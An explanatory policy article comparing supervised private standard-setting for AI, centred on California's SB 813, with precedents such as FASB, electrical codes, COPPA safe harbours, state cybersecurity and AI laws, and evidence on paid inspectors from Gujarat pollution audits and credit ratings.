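# Public-private multistakeholder standard-setting for AI as an alternative to purely statutory regulation

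## How a private standard differs from a law and can acquire legal force

In public-private standard-setting for artificial intelligence (AI), independent experts authorised and supervised by government write and update safety standards. The usual alternative is statutory regulation, in which a legislature, or a public agency it empowers, sets binding rules. Supporters of the public-private approach argue that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to keep up. Opponents object to giving private bodies public authority, especially when satisfying such a body gives a company protection from lawsuits. Both sides wrote to California legislators in 2025 about a bill called SB 813, and their letters appear in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The governor signed a much altered version of the bill on 9 September 2026.

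The dispute concerns who writes the rules, how fast those people can change them, and what legal weight the rules should carry.

A standard is a written specification of what a product, process or organisation should do. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private organisation that accredits the bodies that write national standards in the United States. Its *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) uses the World Trade Organization's wording to distinguish a "standard", which is voluntary, from a "technical regulation", which is mandatory. A standard can acquire legal force if a legislature writes it into a statute, a buyer and seller put it in their contract, or a court uses it to judge whether someone behaved carefully.

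Standards also differ in how much they restrict a manufacturer. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and the maker may use any material that passes. A design standard requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter, so even a better steel pipe would not comply. They recommend performance standards where possible, to avoid impeding innovation. This advice is appealing for AI, whose designs change every few months, but following it requires a good test.

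### Four separate jobs

Running a system of standards involves writing the standard, checking whether a product or company meets it, deciding who is competent and independent enough to do the checking, and punishing violations. A proposal to "let independent experts regulate AI" may mean handing over one of these four jobs or nearly all of them.

Checks on whether a product meets a standard can be more or less independent. A manufacturer can test its own product and declare that it complies, or a buyer can inspect the product. Certification, in the strict sense, is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where the authorities can penalise the maker and get bad products off the market. Accreditation is an assessment of whether a laboratory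 or certifier is itself competent and impartial.

American regulators already divide these jobs with private bodies. For example, private certifiers approve radio transmitters, but the Federal Communications Commission approves the certifiers and requires them to retest samples of certified devices and report the results every year. Makers of children's products must use independent testers, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission keeps control of civil and criminal penalties and recalls.

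In simplified form, the three models divide the work like this:

| Job | Pure statute | Pure self-regulation | Public-private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Legislature or public agency | Companies or their trade association | Independent private body, under government supervision |
| Checking compliance | Public inspectors | The company itself, or an auditor of its choice | Private certifier or auditor |
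| Licensing the checker | No separate step, since the inspectors work for the state | Nobody, or a private accreditor | Public agency |
| Punishing violations | Agency and courts | Customers who leave, or an association that expels the member | Certifier withdraws the certificate; agencies and courts use whatever powers the law leaves them |

Actual schemes rarely fit a single category. Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, the same private organisation would have written standards and certified AI systems against them. Under the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency identifies standards with the help of working groups and designates private auditors as competent. AI companies do not have to hire these auditors.

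### Consensus bodies and expert panels

Most of the private standards that American law relies on come from consensus committees. ANSI (2025) sets the minimum procedure for publishing an American National Standard. The organisation running the project announces it, and outsiders have 30 days to comment. If a commenter objects that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing standard, the two sides must meet to discuss the objection. A committee called the consensus body then takes over. Participation is open to anyone with a direct and material interest, and fees must not keep people out. Each member belongs to an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest, usually based on who employs or sponsors them. On safety standards, the customary limit for each category is a third of the seats.

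The draft then goes out for public comment. The organisers must try to resolve every objection and tell each objector in writing what they decided and why. They report unresolved objections to the committee, whose members may change their votes in response. ANSI's example of a sufficient vote is one in which a majority of the members return a ballot and at least two thirds of those voting for or against approve. People harmed by a procedural failing can appeal, first to the standards developer and then to ANSI.

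Suppose a safety committee has thirty members, ten of them producers. If everyone votes, the producers cannot pass a draft alone or block one that the other twenty support. But if only sixteen members return ballots and four of those abstain, eight votes in favour carry the draft, so the ten producers could pass it alone. A balanced membership therefore protects the other interests only if their representatives take part, which requires time and often an employer willing to pay for it.

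LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which describes the committee behind American laser safety standards, states that ANSI approves the process used to develop a standard, not its technical content. ANSI's rules require a test for domination by one interest only if someone complains in writing. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in sometimes dramatically different ways.

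The members of a small expert panel are appointed because someone judged them knowledgeable and independent, and no industry or consumer group has a claim to a seat. Senator McNerney's office described the bodies in his 2025 bill, SB 813, roughly as independent nonprofit panels that would set voluntary, public standards. A small group that agrees on most things can rewrite a document in weeks, but outsiders have no right to comment, receive a reasoned reply or appeal unless the law grants these rights. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained to the Judiciary Committee that the bill risked shutting out people who know how companies test their systems, and urged California to build on ANSI and its international counterpart, ISO. The complaint is self-interested but has some force, because the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, hold much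 of the practical knowledge about them. How well a panel works depends heavily on who appoints and pays its members.

### Negligence and *The T.J. Hooper*

A standard's legal weight matters most after someone gets hurt. In the United States, an injured person often sues for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), California jurors must ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. The claimant must show that the defendant took less care than that and that this caused the injury, but need not show that the defendant meant any harm. The Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that this kind of liability gives injured people some recourse, and that the risk of it gives everyone else a reason to be careful.

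A natural reply to such a claim is that the whole industry does the same thing. The classic American case answering that reply arose in March 1928, when two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and two barges sank. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a morning radio forecast. The evening forecast was worse, predicting "fresh to strong" winds, but neither tug's master heard it because the radio sets on board, which were the masters' own, were not working. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with receivers.

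Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". An adequate receiver cost little, worked reasonably well and warned of dangers that a crew could learn of in no other way. A federal statute on ships' radios did not change the result, because it covered transmitters for calling help, not receivers for getting news.

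Lawyers cite the case for the rule that following industry custom is evidence of due care but does not settle the matter. Hand's famous sentence went further than he needed, because he also found that there was no custom about receivers. Some tugs had them and some did not, so he could simply side with the more careful owners. Courts still apply the rule, to written industry standards as well as to unwritten practices. A company that followed a standard may show this to the jury, which may still conclude that the standard was too weak or out of date. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, relied on this rule in opposing the 2025 bill. They argued that courts could already take a company's compliance into account if a certifying body produced good standards, and that the company deserved no legal protection if the standards were bad.

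Besides suing for negligence, a claimant can seek compensation by arguing that a product's design was defective, whatever care the maker took. According to the law firm Severson's summary of a 2018 California Supreme Court ruling in a case against Toyota, industry custom generally cannot prove a design safe in such a claim because, as Hand reasoned, all the manufacturers may be lagging. A judge may still admit evidence of custom for the narrower purpose of weighing a design's risks against its benefits. A law that addresses only a developer's "due care" may therefore leave design-defect claims largely unchanged.

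### Degrees of legal force

Legislators can give a standard more weight than ordinary evidence by writing a safe harbour, a provision that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions. They can choose how strong to make this protection. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, and an outside body had certified the robot's software.

A certificate has the least legal force when it is only relevant evidence. The signed version of SB 813 treats audits this way. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The pedestrian must still prove carelessness, and the jury decides how much weight to give the audit.

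A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court must accept until contrary evidence displaces it. The May 2025 version of SB 813 contained one, which the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarised as a presumption that the developer of a certified system exercised reasonable care. Under this presumption, the pedestrian loses unless she can produce evidence against that conclusion. How much this adds to her burden depends on the drafting. She already had to prove carelessness, so a presumption that gives way to any contrary evidence adds little in theory, though it will hurt her case if the developer holds the evidence. A legislature could make her burden much heavier by requiring unusually strong proof to rebut the presumption.

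The European Union uses a presumption of conformity, which operates mainly between a company and its regulator. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, certain AI systems and models that meet an officially recognised "harmonised standard" are presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity. The pedestrian may find it harder to get a regulator to act against the robot's maker, but Article 40 does not itself decide her claim for damages.

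An affirmative defence is a fact that, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim even when everything the claimant alleges is true. SB 813 originally offered such a defence in March 2025, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". The bill made an exception only for intentional misconduct, and the Judiciary Committee's staff described the result as "near total immunity". Strictly speaking, immunity bars the claim altogether, but in either case the pedestrian recovers nothing, even if she can prove that the maker was careless.

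A private standard becomes law when a government makes it mandatory. The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2016), better known as Circular A-119, directs federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of their own unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency can do this by incorporating a standard by reference, meaning that a regulation names the document and requires companies to follow it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, breaking a law counts as negligence if the breach caused the harm and nothing excuses it, so an injured pedestrian no longer has to argue about what a reasonably careful company would have done. A company that complied can still be found negligent, because the jury must decide whether reasonable care required more.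 The law can also lag behind the standard. An agency normally incorporates one dated edition, and if the private body revises its text, the old edition remains the law until the agency acts again.

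## Earlier private standards that the law relied on, 1973 to 2026

Supporters of SB 813 argued that supervised private standard-setting already works in other fields. A January 2026 analysis by California Senate staff, available through GovBuddy, quotes the bill's sponsoring organisation, Fathom, which compared the bill's private bodies to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and LEED, a private rating system for green buildings. LEED is the least useful comparison because it gives a building's owner a label but no protection from lawsuits. The legal histories of FASB and the NIST frameworks are more instructive, as are those of electrical codes and children's privacy programmes, which Fathom did not cite.

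### Accounting standards

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish accounts that follow common rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, has the power to write those rules itself, but since 1973 it has relied on the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private board of seven full-time members. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) recognised the board's standards as "generally accepted" for the purposes of securities law, so public companies must follow them unless the commission directs otherwise.

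The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting frauds, sets the conditions for this recognition. The standard-setter must be a private body, and most of its trustees must have had no association with a public accounting firm for at least two years. It must also have procedures for considering changes promptly, by majority vote, as business practices evolve. FASB's parent foundation appoints the board's members, but the SEC expects to hear about candidates in advance and to give its views. The SEC also refers urgent questions to the board and expects an explanation if the board declines to take one up.

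FASB is closer to a small expert panel than to an ANSI consensus committee. Investors, companies and accountants sit on its advisory councils and comment on its drafts, but they have no vote. Its standards gain legal force more easily than most private standards because the SEC has recognised the board in general, so each new standard binds public companies without a separate vote in Congress or a new SEC rule. The SEC can still reject a standard, though it rarely does. The best-known rejection concerned oil and gas companies in the 1970s.

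Outside auditors check each company's accounts, a separate board oversees the auditors, and the SEC can punish violations. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which has well-known problems. SEC rules presume that accounts are misleading if they depart from the accepted standards, but following the standards does not guarantee protection from liability. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the criminal convictions of three accountants even though expert witnesses had testified that the accounts followed accepted principles. The court treated compliance as persuasive evidence of good faith, but not as conclusive. FASB is therefore a precedent for letting experts write binding rules, but not for the near-total immunity in the first version of SB 813.

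Before 2002, FASB depended partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, which had a direct interest in its decisions. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced these with a compulsory annual fee on public companies. The SEC, which reviews the fee, describes it as an independent and stable source of money. CFO Dive reported that the commission recently approved FASB's fees as consistent with the act. The board no longer has to ask companies for donations, but the commission now has influence over its budget. That influence is a concern because, as CFO Dive also reported, the SEC cut the 2026 budget of the board that oversees auditors by 9.4%, which some observers saw as an effort to limit its enforcement work.

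### Stock options and the pressure on FASB

The hardest test of FASB's independence concerned stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. Under the rules of the 1980s, a start-up that paid an engineer $100,000 in salary and granted her options worth $50,000 would usually report a cost of only $100,000. FASB wanted it to report $150,000. Technology companies relied heavily on options and feared that the change would wipe out much of their reported profit.

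The board took up the problem in the mid-1980s and published a draft in June 1993. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*, more than 500 letters had arrived before the draft came out. Silicon Valley employees organised a protest rally, and the six largest accounting firms sent a joint letter of concern. In May 1994 senators voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding statement that FASB should keep the existing treatment (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). They also passed a nearly unanimous resolution that Congress should not impair the board's objectivity. Beresford (1994), FASB's chairman, wrote to Senator Carl Levin that the second resolution had encouraged his colleagues.

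The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported the proposal, but he now advised the board not to risk its future over it. FASB gave way in December 1994, and board members acknowledged that they had yielded to political pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1994). Levitt later regretted his advice, fearing that it had invited more meddling by Congress.

The weaker standard of 1995 required companies to disclose the cost of options and encouraged them to deduct it from earnings. For about seven years, only a few companies followed this recommendation from the country's official standard-setter. Nearly 300 switched in 2002 and 2003, but by then accounting scandals had made investors suspicious and a compulsory rule looked likely.

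FASB tried again in 2003. The House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the requirement to a company's five top executives, pending a study of the economic effects. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee opposed the bill, and Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing?* (2004) reported that observers did not expect the Senate to take it up. This time the SEC backed the board throughout. FASB issued the rule in December 2004, ten years after its retreat.

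The dispute over asset values in 2009 moved much faster. Fair value accounting requires a bank to record certain assets at their current market price, so a mortgage security that cost $100 and now sells for $60 is recorded at $60. During the financial crisis, banks complained that panicked markets had made these prices meaningless. The resulting losses also reduced the capital that regulators required them to hold. On 12 March 2009 a House subcommittee questioned FASB's chairman, Robert Herz. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, warned that Congress would act if the standard-setters did not, according to the trade-press report *Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value*. Herz agreed to issue guidance within three weeks (Mondaq, 2009).

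FASB proposed changes within days and adopted them on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing. In its announcement, FASB cited more than 600 comment letters and the new disclosures it had added in response, which gave investors something in return for the looser rules. Still, the decision is hard to call independent, because the board had promised legislators a delivery date and the public had about two weeks to comment.

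The same board thus took almost twenty years to settle one question and three weeks to settle another. Neither period had much to do with how quickly seven experts can draft a rule. People who propose expert bodies for AI often stress that such bodies can move fast, and FASB did so in 2009, when legislators and banks wanted it to.

Donors' interests are not the only reason politicians intervene in accounting rules. *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (Bischof, Daske and Sextroh, 2020) compares House members' public statements with their voting records and campaign contributions. It covers 139 members who commented on fair value in 2008 or 2009, and 97 who commented on stock options in 2003 or 2004. In spring 2009, when the debate was about the details of the accounting rule, ties to the financial industry did much to explain who took part. They explained much less in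 autumn 2008, when the debate was about bank bailouts and the strongest supporters of looser rules were conservatives, who apparently hoped to steady the banks without spending public money. These correlations cannot establish any one politician's motive.

Most accounting rules interest only specialists, which makes it easy for a standards board to stay independent. Independence is harder to keep when a rule visibly affects jobs, pay or public money. *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) documents lobbying in Britain and at the international accounting board as well as in the United States. Rules for frontier AI models would affect very large companies from the first day, so an AI standards body should expect political pressure like that of 1994 and 2009 much of the time. The two stock-option fights suggest that such a body depends on its supervising agency. The accounting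 board retreated in 1994 when the SEC's chairman advised it to, and won in 2004 when the SEC held firm, although the recent frauds had also weakened its opponents.

### Electrical and fire codes

The National Fire Protection Association, a private nonprofit, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. Anyone can propose a change. Panels of manufacturers, electricians, inspectors, insurers and others vote on the proposals and publish a draft. After public comment, they prepare a second draft. The association's members can debate remaining disputes at a meeting before a standards council issues the new edition. The association revises its fire codes by the same process. If a serious danger appears between editions, it can issue an interim amendment.

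The fixed timetable is useful in practice because an inspector who has seen a new kind of fire, or a manufacturer with a new safety device, knows when the code can next be changed and does not have to persuade a legislature to reopen the subject.

However, the new edition has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. California's 2025 electrical code, in force since 1 January 2026, is based on the 2023 national edition, although the association had published its 2026 edition some months earlier. Other states skip editions, delete provisions that builders consider too expensive, or leave the decision to local governments. Electricians in different states may therefore follow texts written many years apart. Legislators could shorten the delay by adopting every future edition in advance, but many hesitate, partly because of constitutional limits on handing lawmaking to private bodies.

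Local government inspectors usually check the wiring. Where a state has adopted the code, a breach counts against the electrician in a negligence suit, and compliance is not normally a complete defence, as with other compulsory standards. From the early 1970s the code required ground-fault interrupters, which cut off the current when it leaks through a person's body, in more and more places around the home. Household electrocutions fell over the following decades, but appliances and power tools also became safer, so the code's effect on safety is difficult to isolate.

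A delay of several years is tolerable for wiring, because an old edition still prevents most of the fires that a new one would. Delay is a bigger problem for AI, because a list of tests written three years ago for frontier models might omit the abilities that now cause the most concern. Speeding up the experts would only partly solve this problem if a legislature still had to approve each edition.

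### Safe harbours in children's privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires websites and apps directed at children under 13 to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces the detailed rule. Industry groups and others can write their own guidelines for carrying out the rule and ask the FTC to approve them. The FTC must take public comments and decide within 180 days.

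The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the government's rule, and the group must review each member at least once a year. In return, the FTC treats a company that follows approved guidelines as complying with the rule's main requirements. A member that breaks the guidelines loses this protection, although the FTC will consider its participation when deciding whether to act and what penalty to seek. COPPA gives parents no right to sue, so the safe harbour does not take one away, and it protects companies far less than SB 813's original shield.

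Under COPPA, the FTC supervises the programmes that check their members' compliance. *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, by BBB National Programs, which runs an approved programme, describes the main duties. A programme must tell the FTC each year about any members it has disciplined, keep its records for at least three years, and obtain approval before changing its guidelines. Amendments in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added to these duties. According to the FTC's *COPPA Final Rule* (2025), programmes must now publish a list of their members' certified sites and services and update it every six months. They must also report every three years on the technology and methods they use to assess members. The list is particularly useful because outside researchers cannot check a programme's work without knowing whom it has certified.

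COPPA also supports the claim that private rules can change faster than public ones, at least when an industry programme wants to go beyond the legal minimum. The Future of Privacy Forum's *DRAFT FPF Redline of the 2025 Final COPPA Rule* (2025) notes that the FTC had last updated its rule in 2013 and began considering another update in 2019. It finished in 2025. A programme that wants to revise its guidelines can have an answer from the FTC within about six months. But a programme has much less reason to exceed the legal minimum when its members pay its fees and stricter rules might drive them to a competitor.

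The available evidence on behaviour is discouraging. In 2018 a team led by Irwin Reyes tested 5,855 free Android apps for children and found that many appeared to violate COPPA. Apps with a safe-harbour certificate did little or no better than the rest. The study covered only Android apps and could not show how the certified companies would have behaved without a programme, but effective certification should have produced a visible difference. In 2021 the FTC removed Aristotle International's programme from its approved list after FTC staff questioned how closely the company monitored its members. Nobody appears to have evaluated the 2025 reforms yet.

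### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

In 2018 Ohio's legislators tried to encourage better data security without making any particular standard compulsory. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* offers legal protection to a company that writes a security programme, complies with it, and reasonably conforms to a framework listed in the statute. The listed frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, a set of controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international standards. Businesses already subject to certain federal security laws, such as the rules for health records, can rely on those. Whether a programme is adequate depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

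The reward is an affirmative defence to tort claims, such as negligence, that allege a lack of reasonable security led to a data breach. It does not cover claims for breach of contract or for violating a statute, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* points out. For example, an online shop might promise to delete customers' card numbers after a month, keep them for years and then lose them to hackers. If the shop proves that its security programme met the statute's conditions, a customer's negligence claim fails, but the customer can still sue over the broken promise.

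No outside body has to check the company beforehand. After a breach, the company must prove its conformity, which Hunton Andrews Kurth warned may be hard because many of the frameworks are general and tend to lack formal certification. A judge or jury may be the first outsider to examine the programme closely. Not requiring a certifier avoids the risk that one goes easy on a paying client, but it also leaves the company unsure whether its spending will earn the protection, which weakens the incentive to spend.

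Ohio's method of updating is better than that of the electrical codes. The statute refers to the current version of each framework, and companies have one year to conform after the publisher issues a final revision, without any action by the legislature. This is easier to justify when the framework is optional, because a private revision then changes the conditions for a legal benefit without imposing a new duty. But only the legislature can add a framework to the list, so a better one from a new organisation would have to wait for the legislature to act.

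No published evaluation appears to show whether the law improved security or reduced breaches in Ohio. Such a study would be difficult because companies seldom disclose which frameworks they follow and many breaches go unnoticed. Fathom's letter cited cybersecurity frameworks as proof that this approach works, but that proof is missing in Ohio, where following a framework affects liability. Legislators elsewhere have offered companies less protection. A 2021 Connecticut law protects companies with recognised security programmes only from punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish especially bad conduct.

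### NIST's AI framework in Texas and Colorado

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To measure risk, for example, a company would choose tests of a system's accuracy, security and bias, run them and record the results. The framework sets no minimum score, and NIST does not inspect or certify the companies that use it. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024.

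The NIST framework is voluntary government guidance, not a private standard, although NIST consulted companies, academics and civil society groups while drafting it. Government authorship raises its own problems of independence. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A state law that refers to the latest version will incorporate such changes along with any technical improvements.

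Texas's HB 149 contains such a reference. The governor signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor Signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits companies from, among other things, building or deploying AI intended to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these provisions, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation that the company could have corrected to $200,000 for one that it could not, with further daily fines if the violation continues.

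The Texas law presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed NIST's guidance. This presumption may matter little, since the main prohibitions depend on what the company intended. NIST's generative AI supplement appears in a separate provision, which is worded so awkwardly that two law firms have read it differently. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* treats substantial compliance with NIST's framework, or a similar one, as a defence in itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* gives a narrower reading, in which the company must have discovered its own violation, and following a framework matters only if the company made that discovery through an internal review.

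The narrower reading fits the text better because the framework appears in a list of ways to discover a violation, next to feedback from other people and "red-team" testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Under this reading, a company that follows NIST's advice faithfully but learns of a violation from a newspaper gains nothing from the clause, while under Greenberg Traurig's reading it escapes the penalty. Under either reading, the protection applies to the attorney general's cases under the act and does not set the standard of care for an ordinary negligence suit.

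Texas has no licensed checker, so a company would assess its own compliance with the framework. After receiving a consumer complaint, however, the attorney general can demand information such as a general description of the training data, the company's performance measures and its safeguards. The law has been in force for less than a year, and there appears to be no evaluation of its effect on companies.

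Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, gave the framework a more important role. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating unlawfully in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Companies using AI for these decisions could demonstrate reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. They also had to assess their systems' impact every year. The state left this checking to the companies, with enforcement by the attorney general.

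Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the act, and the legislature later postponed it. In October 2025 he created a working group, and legislators adopted its proposal almost word for word the following spring, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

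The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not mention NIST. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, so companies can no longer use compliance with NIST's framework to show they met that duty. Companies must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the AI's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Complying with the new law is no defence under any other law, and existing product liability claims remain intact.

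Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomed the removal of what it considered vague standards. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* to the loss of important safety and testing requirements. They disagree partly about whether "reasonable care", even with a framework to explain it, is clear enough for a company to know what to do. Experience under the 2024 act does little to settle this. Some companies may have built risk programmes while preparing for the act, but no evaluation appears to have counted these companies or tested whether their decisions became fairer.

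## Private inspectors paid by the companies they inspect, before AI

The Texas and Colorado laws left companies to assess themselves, but most proposals for AI call for an outside inspector. In most industries, as in accounting, the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. It is hard to test how much this arrangement weakens a standard, because usually nobody knows what an honest inspector would have found. A field experiment in India measured the effect directly.

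### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, regulates about 20,000 plants. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sends its report to the plant and the board.

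The scheme required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, the board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

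Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that qualified for private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left 240 under the usual system. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the treatment changed four things:

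- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

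Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks, or backchecks, at some of the plants under the usual system, which showed how honestly the ordinary auditors reported. For particulate matter, a fine dust with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. The auditors also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the backcheck readings fell. A made-up figure in that band lets the client pass without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

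Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, as auditors still put 39% of the dust readings in the narrow band, against 14% in the backchecks. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants in the treatment group. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, rather than only attracting honest ones.

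The plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of this difference came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the overall difference larger. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

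The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. This fits the board's pattern of penalties, which gave those polluters the most to fear from honest reports. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

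The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, which is plausible, though the experiment did not test it. Without backchecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and do no more work. Auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if backchecks were added without random assignment. Random assignment, in turn, does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the tests.

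The researchers estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that two years may be too short to reveal problems such as collusion between auditors and the people checking them.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules provide for auditors to be assigned at random and are meant to supplement public monitoring, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat results suggest that random assignment may help, but they cannot show how much it achieves by itself.

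### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the seller of a bond usually chose the agency and paid for the rating. American regulators had used ratings in their rules since the 1970s. Money-market funds, for example, could hold only highly rated debt, and financial firms could often hold less capital against it. A high rating was valuable to a seller even if buyers doubted it, because many buyers needed it to satisfy their regulators.

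A bank turning home loans into a security could consult several credit rating agencies and hire the most favourable one. A few large banks provided much of this business, so an agency that was stricter than its rivals could lose a lot of money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities given this rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, along with flawed computer models, the pursuit of market share and weak public oversight.

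Those downgrades alone do not prove that payment corrupted the ratings, since many investors with their own money at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams that judged the same kind of complex debt security at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

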